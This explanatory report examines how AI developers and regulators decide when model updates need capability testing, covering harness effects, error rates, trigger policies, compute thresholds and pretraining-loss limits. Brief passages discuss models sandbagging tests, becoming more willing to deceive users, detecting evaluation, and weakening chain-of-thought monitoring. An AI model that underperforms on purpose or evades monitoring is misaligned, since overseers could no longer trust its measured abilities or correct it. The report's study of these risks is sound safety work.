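# Measuring capability change to decide whether an AI model may be updated

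## What it means to let an update through on a measurement

An AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that gains its abilities by training on data. After the first training, developers train models further, connect them to new tools or rewrite the instructions they are given, and some experimental systems edit parts of themselves. Each of these is an update, meaning a change that can alter what an AI system can do. Most updates only make a model more useful. But an update can also give a model one of a few abilities that could do great harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks.

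Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published policies that tie training or release to capability tests, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. A gate is a rule that lets an update through only if stated measurements fall within stated limits. Its stop condition is the reading at which training, deployment or self-modification must halt. A gate is only as reliable as its measurements, and measuring is hard partly because new ability can enter a system at many points.

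### Where an update can add ability

A language model begins as a network of artificial neurons with random connection strengths, called weights. During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of this material. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model that contains a broad range of information.

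Post-training then adjusts the weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples from one field, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones, as judged by people's preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and coding, by a program that checks the answers. Even a little post-training can have a large effect. Researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

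Other updates don't change the weights. A developer can let the model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing power at the time of use. The developer can also change the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The same experts note that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, and less from size alone. A gate applied only to the big pretraining run would miss much of the growth.

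Changing only the harness can raise a model's score by more than 30 percentage points. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the organisers' own harness and 78% in the commercial harness Claude Code. The organisers then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the Claude Code score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. In *StarHarness* (2026), an automated search for a better harness raised GPT-5.4's score on ITBench, a set of IT-operations tasks, from 40% to 75%. Without further tuning, the same harness raised the small model Qwen3.5-27B from 26% to 70%, well above the 51% that the newer GPT-5.5 scored in the ordinary harness.

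Other comparisons give much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, and all but the largest gap lay within statistical error, though the harnesses differed up to fortyfold in the text they consumed per solved task. The effects probably vary between comparisons because general-purpose harnesses of similar quality are close substitutes, while a harness fitted to the task, or one that replaces a poor one, can matter as much as a new generation of model, and only a test can show which case applies.

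A higher score can also mean either that a model succeeds more often at tasks it could already do or that it can do new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects for better harnesses by comparing the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt with the share it solves at least once in many. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, an optimised harness gained 25 points on single attempts but only 3 points over 64 attempts, so most of the gain was reliability. On one question that needed facts from several documents, the old harness never reached the relevant text in 128 attempts, while the new one led to the right answer in 122, so the system could now do something it could not do before. An attacker who can keep retrying already had most of what a gain in reliability offers.

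Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, one model can have many versions, including versions with different fine-tuning or tools. An assessment of the model's risks must generally cover the most advanced of these versions.

### Knowledge, capability and propensity

An update can change a model's knowledge, which is what it has stored, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol. It can also change the model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries and has suitable tools and prompts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition separates competence from performance, and a test measures only performance.

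An update can change a model's knowledge and its capability by different amounts. Fine-tuning on textbooks may raise scores on benchmarks made up of questions about hazardous biology, but those scores don't measure whether the model can guide a novice through the laboratory work, which developers test separately. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could add few facts and still teach the model to use the ones it has.

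Propensity is what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity is modelled as the product of two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only inside a band. For example, a model might choose between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option has the highest expected value, 15 dollars. A reckless model picks the third option and an overcautious one picks the first, so both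 fail even though both may be able to calculate the expected values. Across six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

A capability gate covers what a model knows and can do, but not its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. An update that left every ability unchanged but made the model more willing to deceive its users would pass. Propensity can't be reliably inferred from capability either. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' readiness to use dangerous tools and found that general ability was largely unrelated to the tendency to act unsafely. The case for still gating on capability is that its protection doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A model that cannot plan a network intrusion will not carry one out, either on its own initiative or for a criminal.

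Propensity still affects the measurements. A model with safety training may refuse a question it could answer, and the refusal looks like inability. Developers therefore keep versions that refuse less for testing, as the Frontier Model Forum describes.

### Quality gates and safety gates

AI developers routinely use quality gates, alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification. A quality gate tests whether the new version is better than the old one, and a low score blocks the update. A safety gate tests whether the new version has become too capable, so a high score blocks the update. The same update can therefore pass the first gate and fail the second, as may happen when training makes a model much better at biology.

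Designing a safety gate starts with the decision it has to inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a decision maker who must approve or refuse the release of a system that might enable programmers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. Evaluators work out from this scenario which abilities the attack would need, and then the level at which each becomes dangerous. Developers often begin with the easiest check, which is whether the new model scores below one they have already judged safe. If it does not, they test for specific bottleneck skills, and may then simulate large parts of an attack with human participants.

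A safety gate blocks updates that score too high, the reverse of a quality gate, so different errors matter. If a test underrates a model because a tool crashed or the prompt was clumsy, the developer loses a good update at a quality gate but can let a dangerous one through at a safety gate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that tests before release often overstate how useful a model is in practice. This is little comfort for a safety gate, because a model that disappoints the average office may still give a determined specialist what he needs.

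### False passes and false stops

Like a medical screening test, a safety gate can make two kinds of error. It can let through an update that crossed the threshold (a false pass) or halt one that did not (a false stop). In a hypothetical set of 200 updates, 10 cross the threshold. The gate catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly halts 10% of the rest.

| | Gate halts it | Gate lets it through | Total |
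|---|---|---|---|
| Update crossed the threshold | 8 | 2 (false passes) | 10 |
| Update did not cross | 19 (false stops) | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 halts, about 30%, are justified, so people working under this gate will find that most of its alarms are false. A pass is more reliable, since it lowers the chance that an update has crossed the threshold from 5% to about 1.2%. But that figure depends on how common crossings are, and they should become more common as models approach the threshold. If 50 of the 200 updates crossed, the same gate would let 10 of them through, and nearly 7% of its passes would be false.

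Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false stop. Compared with having no gate, this one prevents 8 false passes but causes 19 false stops, so it is worth using if a false pass is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false stop. A stricter limit that caught 9 of the 10 crossings but halted 30% of the harmless updates would prevent one more false pass and cause 38 more false stops. Tightening the limit that far would be worthwhile only if a false pass were more than 38 times as bad as a false stop.

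For the most dangerous abilities, the ratio could well be that high. After a false stop, the developer can test again and release the update later. After a false pass, the model may already be in the hands of many users, or thieves may have copied its weights, and neither is easy to reverse. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may err on the side of testing too many models. But a false stop can also bring in safeguards that the model doesn't need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that such safeguards can be expensive, rule out beneficial uses and slow development. The paper gives this as the reason for testing at all, because without tests a developer would have to apply the safeguards to every model or to none.

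The 80% in the example also hides something. No gate catches a fixed share of crossings regardless of their size, as Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, make clear with a formal model. They place danger on a single scale, with the threshold at $y^*$ and the model's true level at $y_t$. The test result is the highest level at which any test succeeded, which makes it a lower bound on the truth. If $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$, the chance of detecting a crossing is

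$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

For a model that has only just crossed the threshold, the integral covers a very short range, so the chance of detecting the crossing is near zero. With a constant sensitivity $k$, the model must be about $1.6/k$ past the threshold before the chance reaches 80%. Detection therefore lags behind the crossing, and the lag grows as the tests get weaker. The formula leaves out false stops because it assumes that a model never succeeds at a test above its true level.

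### What "well enough" would require

A measurement can serve as a stop condition only if its error is small compared with the distance to the threshold. Far below the threshold, a crude test is enough, since even a large error would leave the model on the safe side. Close to it, a small rise on a benchmark may correspond to a real step towards danger. Part of the error is statistical noise, which more tasks and more runs reduce. Another part is the elicitation gap, the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability that better prompting, tools or training would show. Repeating the same test does not reduce this gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that, in general, current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

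The result must also come in time. Automated comparisons with an earlier model take days. When a model is near a threshold, tests for bottleneck skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings call for more work. Some developers have tried to save time by testing one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and then using automatic metrics to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds. The Frontier Model Forum called this "not yet reliable" in 2025. For some abilities, testing just before release is too late, because a model that can act on its own, or one worth stealing, is a risk during training. Results also become outdated because users keep finding better prompts and tools after release.

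Finally, the measurement has to resist manipulation by both the developer and the model. A developer under commercial pressure can easily produce a low score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same harness scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a full one. Most leading developers separate their testers from the teams that build the model, and some commit to their methods in writing before testing begins. These arrangements do little to stop the model itself from manipulating the results. According to a safety assessment in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), if a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, then every statement about its ability carries an error that nobody can measure. To address this, the safety case being assessed used controls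 that work the same however capable the model is, such as checks on the code it produces. However, those controls stay in place even if the model doesn't need them, which testing was meant to avoid.

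## Choosing which updates to test and how often

Developers can't run their full set of safety tests on every update. Post-training produces a stream of new versions, an engineer may change the harness in an afternoon, and the tests for dangerous skills can take a couple of weeks. Written policies therefore contain triggers, which are conditions that require a new round of tests. A trigger may depend on computing power, elapsed time, the score on a quick test, or an event such as a public release. An update that meets none of these conditions is approved without testing, so a badly chosen trigger causes false passes however good the tests are.

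### Anthropic's fourfold rule and what replaced it

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which a threefold rise in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms make a ninefold rise in effective compute. If that were one year's progress, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, so the three-month test would nearly always come first.

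The first policy paired this trigger with a buffer. The tests had to give warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, which is more than the factor of four allowed between tests. Any trigger needs a buffer at least as large as the growth it allows between tests, because otherwise a model could cross the threshold before a test gives warning.

Anthropic had trouble following its own rule. In October 2024 it reported that its latest tests had finished three days late, that some had not used basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict with confidence how ability would change across a buffer that large, so it had relied on rough estimates. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its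 RSP*, wrote that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to change the result.

The second version of the policy, from the same month, kept the fourfold rule but extended the three-month interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test more often but less well. Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer and asked only for informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. The forum post criticised the new wording because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, rather than promising one at least every six months.

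Over the following year, Anthropic began to use capability as a trigger for risk reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it made this commitment because it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and doing so took more subjective judgment than the company liked.

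Later that month, version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy and dropped the fourfold rule. Under version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, plus any internal models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already reported on. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

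The policy gives no specific reason for dropping the fourfold rule, but it does explain the general change in approach. Anthropic argues that a developer who paused alone could let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. In the new version, most triggers lead to a published analysis, and Anthropic commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

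A trigger based on judged ability has an advantage over the fourfold rule, because a better harness or a short round of fine-tuning can set it off. But the developer decides what counts as "significantly" more capable. An auditor with access to the records can check a trigger based on computing operations or days by counting them, whereas finding out whether a model is significantly more capable is partly the purpose of the full tests.

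### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice

The other two leading developers also started with numerical thresholds and later moved away from them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed to test models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The three companies chose factors of two, four and six, which suggests that none of them had a firm way to derive the figure.

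OpenAI's April 2025 revision instead lists events that trigger an assessment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. An existing model needs a new assessment if a deployment change, such as publishing the weights or allowing users to fine-tune it, makes the old assessment inapplicable. Small updates and distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, are covered only if their ability has risen unexpectedly. Detecting such a rise requires at least a quick test of small updates too.

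The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for testing the company's most powerful models regularly, and also any model that may show an exceptional increase in ability. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level to flag models that may reach that level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's sixfold buffer serves the same purpose, but DeepMind does not commit to a number.

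The EU Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, combines light and full assessments. During development, companies that sign it run light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they define themselves, based for instance on time, training compute, stage of development or access to new tools. They run a full assessment before putting the model on the market. After that, a company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the change was deliberate, the company must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. It also reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed. The Code comes closest of these schemes to covering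 every kind of update, though the company still judges which changes are material.

### Computing power as a legal trigger

Lawmakers still use numerical compute thresholds, which the companies have given up. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Compute is practical for legislators because a developer knows the approximate figure before training begins, so the duty can start before the dangerous ability exists. It also doesn't require anyone to agree on a test.

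On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions and that the largest models, such as the Fable and Mythos series, may well have used more. The statement therefore establishes that a model can advance the frontier while below the American line, but not that Anthropic's strongest models are below it.

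Better algorithms are the main reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Compute would still be essential, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which a limit on single runs does not cover.

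Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same as the EU's. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic considers its training more efficient. The lower threshold would help only temporarily. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate used as an illustration in Anthropic's policy, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in about two years and one month. The new threshold would then cover models roughly as capable as those the old threshold of 10²⁶ covers now.

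Effective compute would correct for better algorithms, but a developer must train models and compare them to know how much its methods have improved, whereas it can count raw operations in advance. Effective compute is therefore an estimate that only the developer can make, so it lacks much of what makes compute attractive to a regulator.

Compute is an even weaker guide to modified models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵, which is enough to train a model that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk. A short round of fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and a new harness uses no training compute at all. The rule makes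 sense as a way to spare thousands of small companies a model developer's paperwork, but if it were used to decide when to run safety tests, it would miss nearly every update that adds ability with little or no training compute.

Compute is still a useful first filter for models trained from scratch, since very small runs don't need testing. But it can't be used to determine whether a particular update to an already strong model needs testing. McCandlish drew a similar conclusion and wants rules to reflect what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research.

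### Approval in advance for medical devices

In medical regulation, by contrast, the regulator can approve updates before the manufacturer makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do this through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law at the end of 2022. In its December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a plan that describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release a modification that follows the protocol without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

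For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify the test images, the share of fractures the new version must find, and the share of healthy patients it may wrongly flag. If the retrained program failed to meet either requirement, the manufacturer would keep the old version.

This is a quality gate, but a developer could use the same kind of plan for a safety gate by setting upper limits. The advantage is that everyone agrees on the tests and limits before seeing the results, and before anyone has a product to defend. The plan works because the device has one intended use and each change is named in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the abilities that another month of training will bring.

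Anthropic's first policy also relied on tests specified in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or exaggerate known ones, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. The FDA's approach still looks workable for narrow updates, such as connecting a model to one new tool. A plan for a new round of general training could specify who tests, how much effort they put in and what margin they need, but not the complete list of tasks.

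### How much ability grows between two tests

A time trigger is only as good as its assumption about the speed of progress. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If the trend holds, the horizon grows over an interval of $t$ months by the factor

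$$g(t) = 2^{t/3.6}$$

The table gives this factor for several intervals, and also shows what would happen if faster research cut the doubling time in half.

| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 1.19 times |
| 30 days | 1.21 times | 1.46 times |
| 2 months | 1.47 times | 2.16 times |
| 3 months | 1.78 times | 3.17 times |
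| 4 months | 2.16 times | 4.67 times |
| 6 months | 3.17 times | 10.1 times |

Anthropic allows up to six months between Risk Reports, which at the present rate is long enough for the time horizon to triple. A dangerous model need not go unexamined for that long, because a release or a riskier internal model calls for an analysis sooner. But timely examination then depends mostly on these extra triggers, which, unlike the six-month limit, rely on the developer's judgment.

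The formula also gives the time the trend takes to rise from the present horizon $h$ to a threshold $H$, which is $3.6\log_2(H/h)$ months. If a policy set the threshold at 40 hours, a model measured at 20 hours would be 3.6 months away, and one measured at 30 hours about six weeks away. Testing every three months would be adequate in the first case but too infrequent in the second, so the interval between tests should shrink as a model approaches the threshold. It should be shorter still to allow for measurement error.

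These figures are a rough guide, for two reasons. Time horizons are measured largely on software tasks, and skill in biology may grow faster or slower. Capability also rises in steps as new models arrive, so a single model may bring several months of average growth when its training ends, and a fixed testing schedule can't predict when that will happen.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if AI speeds up AI research, one decision to develop the next model could produce a much larger jump in capability than it does today. There are already signs of this speed-up. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's policy treats a doubled rate of progress as a threshold in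 itself if automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. In the policy's illustration, doubling the rate would turn a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute into an 81-fold one. At that rate, effective compute would reach the old fourfold trigger about every four months, and it would rise ninefold between tests held every six months.

### Amodei's waiting period

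Another response to fast growth is to require a waiting period after each new model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He outlines legislation that would include speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A developer could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models for a set time after it is ready, and Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

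On the METR trend, horizons grow by a factor of 1.46 in 60 days and 1.77 in 90. These factors are upper limits on how far the proposal could set a developer back, since a developer who made no progress for 90 days while everyone else stayed on trend would fall behind by a factor of 1.77. The actual setback would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Growth would therefore continue during the wait, but researchers would not use the newest model until testers had time to examine it. Sixty days would give testers time to repeat the tests for bottleneck skills with better elicitation and to follow up on surprises.

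Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, and Amodei said the period might grow. One round of those tests takes about two weeks, which leaves no extra time if the first results are unclear. The mathematician Olle Häggström ridiculed the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The criticism is fair if the aim is to slow the whole process, but even the short wait could keep a developer from putting an unexamined model to work on its successor. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safeguards.

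### Testing before release or during training

Many of the events in these policies are releases, but testing at release is too late if a model is already dangerous inside the company. The gap between internal and public models is large enough to matter. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single fitted score, while its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If the company tested models only at release, it would not yet have tested the stronger one.

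Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dealt with this by applying the same rule to storing a model as to deploying it. Under the 2025 text, the company could do either only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a review before internal deployment. Just before internal deployment seems the latest defensible point for a full test, because from then on the model can affect the company's code, research and next models.

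Tests during training can give even earlier warning, but they are harder to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning, since it may not yet follow instructions. Developers can instead track the model's perplexity on scientific or technical text, which measures how badly it predicts that text. Perplexity changes more continuously than a benchmark score and can be measured before ordinary tests work. Developers can also start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results are close to a concerning level.

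Such quick measurements are good triggers for fuller tests, provided that the developer compares models at similar stages of development, as the Forum recommends. If a developer compares a half-trained checkpoint with last year's finished model, the new one may look weaker because it has had no post-training, and the developer may postpone the full test until the model already has the ability. A checkpoint that has had a short round of the usual fine-tuning gives a better comparison, but preparing it takes some extra computing and a few days' work.

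## Pretraining loss as a limit on how capable a model may become

Developers already track a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts unseen text, while they train it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit for this loss and not go beyond it until they are better at monitoring their models. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and argued that loss would make a poor limit. Both think the measure is useful for research, but they disagree about how much of a model's capability it leaves out.

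### How to calculate the loss

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

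$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, or the model's average surprise. The word "chocolate" adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if the model gave it 5%. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, so it carries the same information. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the loss of the base model, before any post-training.

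The loss also measures how far the model could compress the text. A compressor saves space by giving likely tokens short codes. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the ideal code for a token of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long, so dividing the loss by $\ln 2$ gives the average number of bits per token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

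No model can bring the loss down to zero, because part of any text is unpredictable. Over a long text, the loss is the sum of two terms:

$$L = H + D$$

$H$ is the entropy of the text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, and $D$ is the model's additional loss. Training can reduce only $D$, and nobody knows $H$. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve $D$ if $H$ were 0.60, but would cut it by only about a sixth if $H$ were 0.30. Equal drops in loss need not bring equal gains in ability, so it is hard to say how far below the loss of today's models a limit should be set.

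A lower loss doesn't always mean more right answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model's perplexity gets worse if its confidence rises without a large enough rise in accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its preferred answer a probability of 80%, and is right 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but gives its preferred answer a probability of 97%, so its loss on each mistake is 3.5 and its average loss is 0.55. Under a loss limit, the second model would count as the weaker one.

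### Comparing scores between developers

Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for its strongest internal model. OpenAI's run from 0.99 to 0.73. The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable, so Claude 1's lower loss doesn't show that it predicted text better than OpenAI's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. The test texts presumably differ too, since OpenAI took its text from its own codebase.

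An evaluator can correct for the splitting by dividing the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes, $B$, instead of the number of tokens:

$$L_{\text{byte}} = \frac{N}{B}\,L$$

Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 200, or 0.20 per byte, so they predict the passage equally well. Yet a rule that loss may not fall below 0.70 per token would block the second model but not the first.

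Several OpenAI researchers replied to this criticism that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but developers would have to agree to the adjustment and run their models on the same text. Even OpenAI's own curve may contain a break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and that the published figures may not correct for this.

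The test text also has to be long enough to keep random error small. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006, and the average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.002. The real error is larger because the losses on neighbouring tokens are correlated, although comparing two models on the same text cancels part of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its set is small. Random error of this size hardly affects the measured difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it would matter for a model within a few thousandths of a limit.

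### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the claim that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. In Pachocki's view, surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. A measure based on perplexity could therefore be a shared benchmark for general intelligence, no matter how much of the development process AI has taken over.

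Pachocki supports this with the losses of OpenAI's models on internal code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them today. Loss has an advantage here over a set of test tasks, which can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to look for.

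Much of today's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He also expects this monitoring to degrade further as the loss falls, and models to detect more often that they are being trained or tested. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit. He leaves the first limit for the industry to agree on.

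Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, welcomed the publication and hoped other companies would follow. She called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around in many potential pacing regimes", where pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, was less sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

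The main practical advantage of a loss limit is that developers cannot get around it by training more efficiently, as they can with a compute threshold. Loss also falls gradually during training, so a developer can watch it approach the limit and stop. 机器之心 reports two more of Pachocki's reasons. Loss does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which can carry its own risks.

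Pachocki himself named four difficulties: comparing scores across companies, relating a loss figure to a test that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low the loss can go.

### How soon a limit would take effect

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months, compared with about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years at the old rate.

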